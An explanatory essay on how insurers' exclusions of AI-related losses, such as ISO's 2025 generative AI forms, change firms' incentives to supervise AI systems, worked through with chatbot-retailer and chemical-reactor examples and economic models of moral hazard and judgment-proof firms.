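# When refusing to insure a technology reduces safety effort

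## What does it mean to refuse to insure a technology?

Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees, for a fee, to pay what a business owes to people it has injured or whose property it has damaged. Insurers occasionally exclude an entire technology, so that the policy pays nothing for losses connected with it, however carefully the business uses it. Some insurers have begun to do this with artificial intelligence, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. (Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance market, which gains when ordinary policies leave a gap.) Such a refusal changes how much a firm gains by being careful, but it is not obvious whether the gain rises or falls.

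In this invented example, an online furniture retailer lets an AI chatbot answer customers' questions. The chatbot tells a buyer that a tall bookcase needs no wall bracket. The bookcase falls on a visitor, who sues the retailer. The visitor is a third party, someone outside the contract between the retailer and its insurer.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways the visitor might win under US law. Negligence law requires reasonable care against foreseeable physical injury. Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for harm caused by defects in a product or in the information that comes with it, even without proof of carelessness. Courts might also extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, though Weil and colleagues consider this only plausible. For simplicity, suppose the retailer must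 pay for any harm its chatbot causes.

The retailer passes this risk to an insurer for a yearly fee, the premium. Its policy has a deductible, the first part of any claim, which the retailer pays itself (here $25,000). It also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay (here $1 million), so a $3 million judgment would leave the retailer to pay roughly $2 million. Finally, it has exclusions, clauses naming the losses the insurer won't cover.

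### What insurance does to precaution

Suppose a serious accident would cost $1 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year if nobody supervises the chatbot. Having staff check every safety-related answer would cost $4,000 a year and halve that chance. The expected loss (probability times harm) would fall from $20,000 to $10,000, so the checks are worth buying. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, states the general problem as choosing the spending on care, x, that minimizes x + p(x)h, where h is the harm and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. For the retailer, this sum is $20,000 without checks and $14,000 with them.

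A retailer that has to pay the $1 million itself will buy the checks, but an insured one may not. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, an accident costs the retailer only its deductible. Cutting a 1-in-50 chance of losing $25,000 to a 1-in-100 chance is worth $250 a year, far less than the $4,000 the checks cost. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. A bigger deductible would help, but here it would have to exceed $400,000 for the checks to pay for themselves, and a retailer that can comfortably lose that amount has much less need for insurance. Shavell notes that some countries delayed the sale of liability insurance because of concerns about moral hazard, and that the Soviet Union banned such insurance outright.

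The insurer can also use risk-based pricing, charging less to retailers that have the checks. Leaving aside its own costs and profit, it charges about $20,000 to a retailer without checks and about $10,000 to one with them, so even a fully insured retailer saves $10,000 in premiums by spending $4,000 on checks. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article for the Cato Institute, liken premiums of this kind to a tax on harm. Each policyholder can weigh the cost of a safeguard against the higher premium for going without it, so the insurer doesn't have to require the safeguard.

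All of this requires the insurer to know about the checks. Insurers send out long application forms, inspect some sites, and can rescind a policy if an answer on the form turns out to be materially false. When they can't see precautions, they can still use experience rating, which raises a policyholder's premium after losses and lowers it after clean years. Ben-Shahar and Logue point to evidence that experience rating has made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms, presumably because a large firm has enough injuries for its record to reflect how safe it is. Experience rating works less well for rare accidents. The retailer without checks has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a serious accident, and the retailer with checks has a 90 percent chance, so an insurer can hardly distinguish them if both have clean records.

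That ignorance also causes problems before anyone buys a policy. If half of all retailers check their chatbots and the insurer charges everyone the average of $15,000, the careful ones pay $5,000 more than their expected losses, and some of them will go without insurance. The careless ones pay $5,000 less than theirs, so they stay. As careful retailers leave, the premium has to rise toward $20,000, a process called adverse selection. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* gives a hypothetical example of the same problem with two AI laboratories. An insurer puts both in one price tier, although only one tests its models rigorously before release, so the safer laboratory subsidises the riskier one.

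### Three ways of saying no

An underwriter, the person who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, turns down a retailer because nobody supervises its chatbot. A competitor with better practices gets a policy. This is a refusal, but the retailer can hire staff to supervise the chatbot and apply again.

The underwriter could instead offer a policy on condition that staff check the chatbot's safety-related answers, and the insurer may refuse to pay a claim if it turns out they did not. Cyber insurers already do something similar. Trout describes how they have settled on requiring certain security controls, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Like a price, such a condition rewards care, but only at a threshold. A retailer gets full cover if it meets the required standard and none if it falls short, and care beyond that standard may earn no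 extra reward.

Under a blanket exclusion, by contrast, the insurer renews everybody's policy but adds a clause that removes cover for all losses connected with AI. A retailer that checks every chatbot answer is treated the same as one that checks none, and neither can get covered by improving its chatbot. They can switch the chatbot off or look for another insurer that sells the missing cover separately. Turning away every applicant with a chatbot has the same effect, even if the insurer decides each application separately.

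Writers on insurance tend not to distinguish between these acts. *Outsourcing regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) lists refusal to insure and exclusions among the techniques insurers use to regulate safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists tools against moral hazard and puts refusing to insure in the same entry as conditional cover. Treating refusal as a safety tool seems right when an underwriter rejects a careless applicant, because careful applicants can still get insurance. It is also right for a narrow exclusion, such as one for harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. It is much less clearly right for a clause that treats careful and careless users alike.

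### What the exclusion replaces

Before its insurer added the clause, the retailer probably had silent cover. Its policy dates from before chatbots, covers bodily injury, and does not specify how the injury must occur. The insurer would therefore quite likely owe the visitor's damages, although it never charged for the risk. Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses, and the insurer charges a premium for them. The difference affects who pays, and it also affects safety, because a retailer that is not charged for the chatbot's risk gets no discount for supervising the chatbot.

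Trout argues that insurers now carry unpriced exposure to AI catastrophes through silent cover and might drop it all at once after a large loss, as they did with terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects then stalled, because banks often require such insurance before lending.

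Those building sites illustrate a distinction that Shavell first developed in 1980, between care and activity. Care is precaution per unit of use, and activity is the amount of use. For drivers, care includes how fast they drive, and activity is the number of miles they cover. For the retailer, care is checking each of the chatbot's answers, and activity is the number of customers it sends to the chatbot. A firm that loses insurance can take more care by supervising the chatbot better, or reduce activity by using it less.

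Insurance prices can also affect how much a firm uses a technology without affecting how carefully it uses it. An insurer that sets premiums by company size or by the scale of AI deployment gives no credit for checks, but its premiums still rise with use. Trout points out that even crude pricing therefore discourages excessive activity. By contrast, in Shavell's analysis, a firm liable only for negligence owes nothing for accidents that happen despite due care, so it engages in the risky activity too much.

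### Two meanings of self-insurance

When its policy excludes AI, the retailer pays for AI losses itself, which businesses call self-insuring. It might set up a reserve. A bigger company might own a captive, an insurance company that exists to insure its parent. According to Trout, Google and Microsoft already do.

Economists often use "self-insurance" in a different sense. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, in a 1972 paper, used it for spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens, and used "self-protection" for spending that makes the loss less likely. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) restates the two definitions, and *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) still uses them. The retailer's checks are self-protection by these definitions. Keeping a record of which customers received which advice would be self-insurance, because the retailer could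 use it to warn the rest after one accident.

Some texts mix the two usages. Ehrlich and Yin count a medical savings account as self-insurance, although the account pays for an illness without making it milder. *Consumption vs. Production of Insurance*, a paper on why some firms carry their own risks, says that "self-insurance rewards self-protection but forgoes the pooling of risk". That sentence uses self-insurance in the business sense and self-protection in Ehrlich and Becker's. From here on, self-insurance means bearing one's own losses, and loss reduction means spending that makes a loss smaller.

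### The puzzle

Under a blanket exclusion, the retailer pays the whole $1 million instead of a $25,000 deductible, and a firm that pays for its own accidents has a strong reason to prevent them. The Cato Institute article quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 1983 that the more and better insurance people have against an event, the less incentive they have to avoid it. By the same reasoning, taking insurance away should make firms safer. On this view, a blanket exclusion is a deductible with no upper limit and should eliminate moral hazard.

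But the retailer has also lost its insurer for the chatbot. If that insurer used to charge $10,000 less for a supervised chatbot, the retailer no longer gets the discount. It also no longer faces any requirement that staff check the answers, or has to state on an application form who checks them. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurance turns "the vague threat of liability" into a concrete set of measures, and that it supplies know-how as well as incentive. If they are right, a retailer without an insurer is left with that threat alone.

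Trout calls the balance of these forces the net regulatory effect of insurance. It is positive when insurers' efforts to reduce losses more than make up for the moral hazard that their cover creates. He writes that nobody disputes that this sometimes happens, only how often, how strongly and under what conditions. Ehrlich and Yin also conclude, from economic theory, that insurance can either displace or encourage efforts to prevent a loss, depending largely on whether insurers monitor those efforts and reward them with lower premiums. They think such rewards are rather unlikely in typical health insurance, where everyone in a pool pays the same rate.

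The retailer has the same financial incentive to check the chatbot's answers with or without insurance. Checking cuts its expected losses by $10,000 a year if it is uninsured, and saves it the same amount if it is insured at a premium that reflects the checks. The savings are equal only because the example assumes that the retailer has $1 million to lose and that the insurer can see clearly what the staff are doing.

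## Which AI losses have insurers stopped covering, and why?

If the furniture retailer's next policy has an AI exclusion, its insurer probably took the clause from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Most US insurers build their policies from ISO's standard wording. According to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. In July 2025 ISO published clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability insurance, the kind of policy that would cover the bookcase accident. Insurers could use them from January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes these clauses, along with new exclusions for assault and human trafficking in the same filing, as additional tools for underwriters.

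### What the clauses remove

The broadest of these forms, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). That last category includes libel and copyright infringement in advertisements. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for harm caused by a firm's products or finished work.

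Under CG 40 47, the retailer would have to pay the visitor hurt by the bookcase. Under CG 40 48, its insurer would still owe those damages, because a broken leg isn't an advertising injury, but the retailer would have to pay any damages itself if the chatbot libelled a competitor. CG 35 08 would matter only if the retailer had bought the separate products cover.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the full definition, which lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples. A chatbot clearly fits, but other systems are harder to classify because "responses" could mean almost any output. Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) gives the example of an AI vision system that lets defective parts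 through on a production line. Most people wouldn't call that system generative, but an insurer could argue that passing or rejecting a part is a response.

The words "arising out of" also reach a long way. A contractor might use AI for one cost estimate and do the rest of a job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay, as Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, explains. It makes no difference whether an engineer checked the estimate first. Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh objects that AI will soon be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss, a remark that Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports. (Marsh earns its living by finding cover for businesses, so it has reasons to dislike broad exclusions.)

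The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own, wider clause, which excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". It applies to all AI, not just generative AI, even if the AI doesn't belong to the policyholder. Policy analysts worry most about the word "alleged". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, notes that the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved, however weakly. The clause also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from an AI.

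But Berkley designed this clause for directors' and officers' liability insurance (claims against a company's managers), errors and omissions insurance (professional mistakes) and fiduciary liability insurance, so it would not affect the retailer's bookcase claim, which falls under general liability. It is also uncertain whether courts will read any of these clauses as broadly as their wording allows. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Insurance Journal interviewed in July 2026, said there was still no leading case.

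ISO is also working on exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as produce text. Verisk confirmed this on July 10, 2026, according to CSIS. The existing definition already seems to include many agents, because they run on language models. A separate form might let an insurer exclude agents but keep covering chatbots that only answer questions.

### Forms, filings and policies

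ISO first has to publish a clause, and the retailer's insurer generally has to file it with the state's insurance regulator. The clause affects the retailer only once an underwriter attaches it to the retailer's policy, usually at renewal. Nearly all the published numbers are about the filing step.

CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI losses. PYMNTS adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. The approval rate doesn't measure what share of businesses have lost cover.

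The largest count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to July 31, 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records are filings rather than policies, and "in force" means that an insurer may now use the form in that state. Sixty insurers that each filed one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia would produce 3,000 records, even if no policy had changed. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the 2,369 records, but they are not evidence for its headline. The headline may still be true, since one insurer can attach a form to thousands of policies.

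Some insurers file exclusions they don't intend to use soon. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase, but that it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Filing gives AIG the option to apply it later. Insurers also file early to be ready for the main renewal seasons, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

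The counts can also be too low. Surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks outside the standard market, generally don't need a regulator's approval for their wording, and Independent Agent reports that some of them already use AI exclusions.

There is little evidence from renewals. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought competition might slow it, because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, which seems not to have happened. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in which most insurers were still silent on AI. By November,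 *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies.

Some policies therefore probably contain these clauses, but most probably didn't as of autumn 2026, and nobody seems to have a reliable count. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), another seller of AI cover, estimated in July that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in silent cover, which would be unlikely if exclusions were already standard. CSIS thinks exclusions could become the norm at the next round of renewals.

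### Why insurers want to exclude AI

Insurers have a traditional checklist for deciding whether they can insure a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982, and it has nine criteria. In October 2025 the insurance industry's own think tank applied them to generative AI. The Geneva Association (2025) gave these reasons:

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Problem with generative AI |
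|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge where nobody has validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One failure could disrupt many services or go on for a long time |
| Average loss | A moderate typical claim | Misinformation or regulatory fines could make claims very large |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the odds | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
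| Information asymmetry | Knowledge close to the policyholder's own | Insurers struggle to verify AI systems and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty pushes prices up, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits that both sides can accept | Insurers may hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may reduce acceptance |
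| Legal permissibility | Reasonably settled law | Copyright, liability and AI law are all changing |

The association's research summary in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. The full report describes its ratings as subjective and open to debate. One passage in the CSIS paper lists loss frequency instead of average loss, which appears to be a mistake.

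Information asymmetry matters most for safety, because insurers can base prices on risk only if they can observe it. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in mid-2025 and found that underwriters collect little data on customers' use of AI. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks at all. If that's right, the typical exclusion removes cover that never included a discount for safety.

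Insurers can reduce some of this ignorance by asking applicants questions. Underwriters at Beazley already ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. A Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies found that firms which use generative AI often, or have had severe failures with it, want AI cover most. Jia and colleagues take this as a hint of adverse selection, which an insurer could guard against by asking on the application form how often a firm uses AI and what has gone wrong.

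The argument about average losses is also weaker than it looks. To show how much AI losses vary, CSIS lists 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost after criminals faked a video of its executives, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. It attributes all of them to AI confidently generating false content. But the Arup loss was a fraud and the Anthropic settlement was over copying, and insurers normally cover such risks under different policies. The range of losses from chatbots that give bad advice might be much narrower, although there are too few claims to be sure.

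US lawsuits about generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo's data, though they must have started from a low base. McMullin says most AI litigation concerns intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Few cases involve physical injury or property damage, which make up most of what CG 40 47 removes from coverage. One exception is the suit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers seem to be acting more out of fear of future claims than in response to claims they have already paid.

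### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Insurers most fear many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with the same risk as the unsupervised chatbot in the earlier example, a 2 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects 20 claims a year and will have between 10 and 35 in more than 99 years out of 100. It can charge each retailer about $20,000, plus something for costs and bad years, and be fairly confident of staying solvent.

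Now suppose that all 1,000 retailers use the same language model, and that the 2 percent is the yearly chance that an update makes the model give dangerous advice about bookcases. Most years there are no claims, but about one year in 50 all 1,000 retailers have one, and the insurer owes $1 billion. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, but it would take 50 years of premiums to cover one bad year, so the insurer needs about $980 million more in capital. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, each retailer has to pay $49,000 a year on top of its $20,000 premium.

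Real cases would fall between these two. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider dependence on a few shared models the only AI risk that is truly new to insurers. They regard other difficult cases, such as companies that deliberately exaggerate their use of AI, as old problems in a new form.

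Correlated losses within one firm threaten an insurer less than correlated losses across many policyholders. The faulty vision system that Lyons describes could produce thousands of identical claims, but all would be against one manufacturer, and its policy limit would cap what the insurer pays. When the claims come from 1,000 policyholders, each policy's limit caps only the payout on that policy, not the insurer's total.

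An insurer could respond by asking its customers which models they use and capping its total exposure to each model. Some insurers have taken a cruder approach in cyber and errors and omissions policies, covering AI losses only up to a small part of the policy's limit. Both methods would leave some cover for an isolated mistake, such as a retailer's chatbot giving one customer bad advice. A full exclusion removes that cover too, even though this is an ordinary liability risk. Care still matters when retailers share a model, because those whose staff check safety answers will catch some of the bad advice from the faulty update and so add fewer claims to the $1 billion.

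### What a firm can still buy

Some insurers sell affirmative cover for AI. Munich Re, for example, has offered aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. According to the Geneva Association, Munich Re's experts examine the system first, and the price depends on its error rate. This is close to pure risk-based pricing. One version of aiSure covers the customer's own financial losses without anyone having to sue. That helps a bank with a faulty screening tool, but it wouldn't compensate the retailer's injured visitor.

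Armilla, an agency backed by two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, covers legal costs and damages when a model performs badly or outputs fabricated information, with limits of up to $25 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines, so its customers don't need a separate AI policy. Leung and colleagues also draw on product material from HSB, part of Munich Re.

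Testudo's product, launched in January 2026, comes closest to filling the gap that CG 40 47 leaves. It covers injury and property damage from relying on an AI's output, as well as defamation, copyright infringement and leaks of protected information. The policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers claims that people bring while it is in force. Testudo aimed it at businesses that use another company's AI, such as the retailer, and didn't plan to insure those that develop or customize models. It also promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the policy easier to buy, but it's unclear how Testudo would find out whether the retailer's staff check the chatbot's answers.

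An add-on to AXA XL's cyber insurance covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can examine a customer's own model much more easily than one the customer rents.

The sellers that PYMNTS lists offer limits from $2 million to $50 million, at premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Even the lowest of those limits is twice the $1 million in the retailer's old policy, though the largest AI developers need far more than the highest. But in August Rosanes reported that no "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed in the buyer's state, offered a replacement, so a small contractor would have to look in the specialist market. By contrast, separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO wrote its cyber exclusions.

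### How blanket are the exclusions?

In a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of business insurance, CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The table is doubtful evidence of the retreat by insurers that CSIS sees in it, because the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 Aon document that was written well before the ISO forms existed. Many of the 90 combinations are also ones nobody would expect to be covered, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. The table still shows general liability insurance covering bodily injury and property damage from AI, and those are the entries that CG 40 47 would change.

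Other policies may still cover AI losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says that directors' and officers' policies and cyber policies may cover claims that a company overstated what its AI can do, and that cyber or property insurance may cover the interruption when an AI logistics system fails. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that the market is "sorting AI risk by peril" as some insurers take on risks that others drop. They relied on public descriptions and counted a threat as covered if the marketing named it, so they describe their results as an upper limit on how much cover exists.

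"Blanket" therefore describes CG 40 47 accurately within a single policy, where the retailer's care makes no difference, but exaggerates its effect across the insurance market, because a firm can buy other cover if it knows about the gap and can afford the premium. Small and medium-sized firms are the most exposed, according to PYMNTS, because they often have no specialized insurance. Lam argues that if underwriters couldn't exclude AI from a policy, they might refuse to insure the business at all, and the retailer would then also lose its cover for slippery floors and falling stock.

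## When does losing insurance make a firm less careful?

The furniture retailer had the same reason to check its chatbot's answers with or without insurance, because it had $1 million to lose and its insurer could see what the staff were doing. Both of these assumptions may not hold when an accident is more expensive.

Suppose two chemical manufacturers each let an AI system control a reactor. The larger firm has $200 million in assets and the smaller firm has $20 million. An explosion would do $100 million of damage to the neighbors, and the manufacturer would be liable for it even if it had taken every precaution. Round-the-clock supervision by engineers would cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an explosion from 4 percent to 1 percent. Supervision would therefore prevent $3 million of expected harm a year, three times what it costs.

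Without insurance, the larger firm stands to lose $100 million. Supervision saves it $3 million a year, so it hires the engineers. The smaller firm can't lose more than the $20 million it has, whatever a court awards. The same fall in risk saves it only $600,000 a year, so it doesn't hire the engineers.

Economists call the smaller firm judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. In his model, firms with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth. In the example, a firm needs about $33 million before supervision is worth its cost. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. One of Shavell's cases is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of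 doing billions of dollars of damage.

Now suppose both manufacturers have a policy that pays the whole $100 million. If the premium is the same with or without the engineers, neither firm gains by hiring them. If the premium fully reflects the risk, it is $4 million a year without the engineers and $1 million with them (leaving out the insurer's costs and profit). Each firm then saves $3 million in premiums by spending $1 million on engineers, so even the smaller one hires them.

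| Insurance | Yearly gain from supervision, larger firm | Yearly gain from supervision, smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million: hires | $0.6 million: does not hire |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing: does not hire | Nothing: does not hire |
| Full cover, premium fully reflects risk | $3 million: hires | $3 million: hires |

The effect of an exclusion depends on the policy it replaces. If the old premium was flat, the exclusion leads the larger firm to hire engineers, which cuts its expected harm from $4 million to $1 million a year. The smaller firm also has more reason to be careful than before. It would buy an equally effective safeguard for $500,000, but it still doesn't hire the engineers. If the old premium fully reflected risk, the larger firm keeps its engineers after the exclusion and the smaller firm dismisses them.

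If every insurer adopted an exclusion, it would affect firms much as a law against buying the cover would, which Shavell analyzed in the same paper. He found that, among firms that wanted cover, such a ban generally moves care away from the efficient level if insurers could have observed that care, and presumably raises care if they could not. To show the danger of unobserved care, he describes a utility that has $200 million and must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the policy removes the utility's reason to train them better. Without the policy, the utility would at least have its own $200 million at stake.

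### The general condition

Most premiums reflect only some of a firm's precautions. Let A be the firm's assets, H the harm, and C the part of the harm within the policy's limit (at most H). The firm pays the deductible, D, out of C, and the insurer pays C − D. When the insurer's expected payments fall, the firm receives a share s of the reduction as a lower premium. If supervision reduces expected payments by $3 million a year and the insurer cuts the annual premium by $750,000, s is 0.25.

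Without insurance, the firm's gain from each percentage point of reduced accident probability is proportional to

min(A, H)

where "min" means the smaller of the two. With insurance, it is proportional to

D + s(C − D) + min(A − D, H − C).

This second expression adds the deductible, the part of the insured loss reflected in the premium, and the harm above the policy's limit, which the firm pays for until its money runs out. Multiplying either expression by the fall in probability (here 0.03) gives the gain in dollars. An exclusion weakens the firm's incentive only if the second expression is larger than the first.

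For a firm that can pay for all the harm, the second expression simplifies to H − (1 − s)(C − D). Since the first expression is H, the second can be larger only if s is above 1. So if a solvent firm understands its risks and is risk-neutral (it cares only about average costs), losing insurance can make it less careful in only one case. This case arises because insurers add a margin to expected losses, known as a loading, to cover their expenses and profit. With a loading of 30 percent, supervision would cut the larger firm's premium by $3.9 million instead of $3 million. The firm would then buy a safeguard costing $3.5 million, and would stop buying it after an exclusion. But that safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents, so its loss is little reason for concern.

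For the smaller firm with full cover and no deductible, an exclusion reduces the incentive to take care if s times $100 million was more than $20 million, which means s was above 0.2. The exclusion changes the firm's decision about the engineers only if s was at least one third, because the premium has to fall by at least $1 million to pay for them. At an s of 0.25, an exclusion would lower the firm's gain from hiring them from $750,000 to $600,000. That would lead it to drop an equally effective safeguard costing $700,000, but it wouldn't hire the engineers with or without the exclusion.

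A deductible lowers the value of s at which insurance encourages more care than going uninsured. If the smaller firm had to pay the first $10 million, insurance would give it the stronger incentive once s passed about 0.11, and it would hire the engineers once s reached about 0.26. A deductible alone wouldn't be enough to make the firm hire them, because even one that took all its assets would make supervision worth just $600,000 a year.

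A policy with a low limit can give a firm more reason to be careful than it would have uninsured. Suppose the smaller firm's policy covers only $50 million of the $100 million. An explosion would still bankrupt the firm, so it has as much reason to avoid losing its $20 million as it would without insurance. If the premium depends on risk, it can also save money by reducing the risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives a similar case. A person with $100,000 who might do $1 million of harm gains $100 by reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover at a premium that reflects care, the same reduction also saves $500 in premiums. If the premium doesn't depend on care, the cover slightly weakens the incentive, because the firm can't lose in court what it has already spent on premiums.

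Ordinary business policies often have limits far below $100 million. If a manufacturer loses $1 million of cover, its gain from preventing a $100 million explosion changes by at most $30,000 a year. An exclusion in such a policy can greatly affect how a firm guards against million-dollar accidents, but it has very little effect on how the firm guards against catastrophes.

### Cover that was never priced

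If s is zero, the second expression can't exceed the first, whether the firm is rich or poor. The insurer has been bearing losses without rewarding firms for preventing them, so when it stops covering them, firms have either more to lose or the same amount. This case applies to many AI exclusions, because insurers apparently charged nothing for most of the AI losses they covered silently. As far as prices go, excluding those losses should make firms more careful or leave them as careful as they were.

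s may never have been exactly zero, because an insurer that knows nothing about a firm's engineers can still use experience rating, basing the premium on past claims. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, use a two-period model to work out when the threat of a higher premium induces care. The threat has no effect if the insurer already knows how risky each customer is, because it then learns nothing from an accident and leaves next year's premium unchanged. It works when the insurer is unsure, since a customer with a clean record looks like a better risk and pays less. They suspect that with more periods, customers might even take more care than is efficient in order to look like better risks.

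If a $100 million claim raised the larger firm's later premiums by $30 million in total, s would be 0.3. But the smaller firm could close down rather than pay a surcharge bigger than its assets. Unless its future profits are worth more than it owns today, the threat of a surcharge gives it no more reason to be careful than the threat of bankruptcy does, so experience rating alone is unlikely to make it more careful with insurance than without. Only a premium that it must pay before the accident avoids the limit set by its assets.

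Insurers could also have started to price AI risks if they had kept covering them. In that case, an exclusion does not reduce safety today, but it removes a discount that the smaller firm might have had in a few years. How much that matters depends on what insurers could observe. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model cover for medical diagnosis software in which the insurer sees the losses but never the developer's effort, so the developer's reason to collect more training data comes from the share of losses it still pays.

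### Why the smaller firm would not buy the cover

In the bottom row of the table, the smaller firm has full cover at a premium that reflects risk, and it pays $1 million a year for insurance and $1 million for engineers. Uninsured and unsupervised, it would face a 4 percent chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $800,000 a year. Full cover and the engineers would therefore cost it an extra $1.2 million a year, nearly all for the benefit of the neighbors.

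Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) illustrates the point with a household-scale example in the same proportions. A person with $20,000 in assets has a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000. Full cover costs $10,000, and 80 percent of that pays for liability the buyer could not have paid anyway. Buying a little cover is no better, because the accident still ruins the buyer and all the insurance money goes to the victim. Parra and Winter show that when accidents vary in size, the best policy for a buyer with limited assets pays losses in full up to some level and nothing above it.

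The smaller firm will therefore buy the kind of insurance that makes it more careful only if someone else requires it to. Trout argues that a legal mandate is necessary for this reason. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, favor a mandate for owners of underground fuel tanks. Banks can also require insurance before lending, and customers can require it before signing a contract.

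The outcome depends on whether the party that required the insurance notices the exclusion. A bank that insists on cover for explosions caused by AI will refuse to lend, and the smaller firm will have to switch off the system or find another insurer. Then it doesn't matter that the firm would have dismissed its engineers. But a policy with an AI exclusion may satisfy a contract that requires only "general liability insurance". In that case the smaller firm keeps the system running, stops paying for the cover and dismisses the engineers, which is probably the most dangerous combination in the example.

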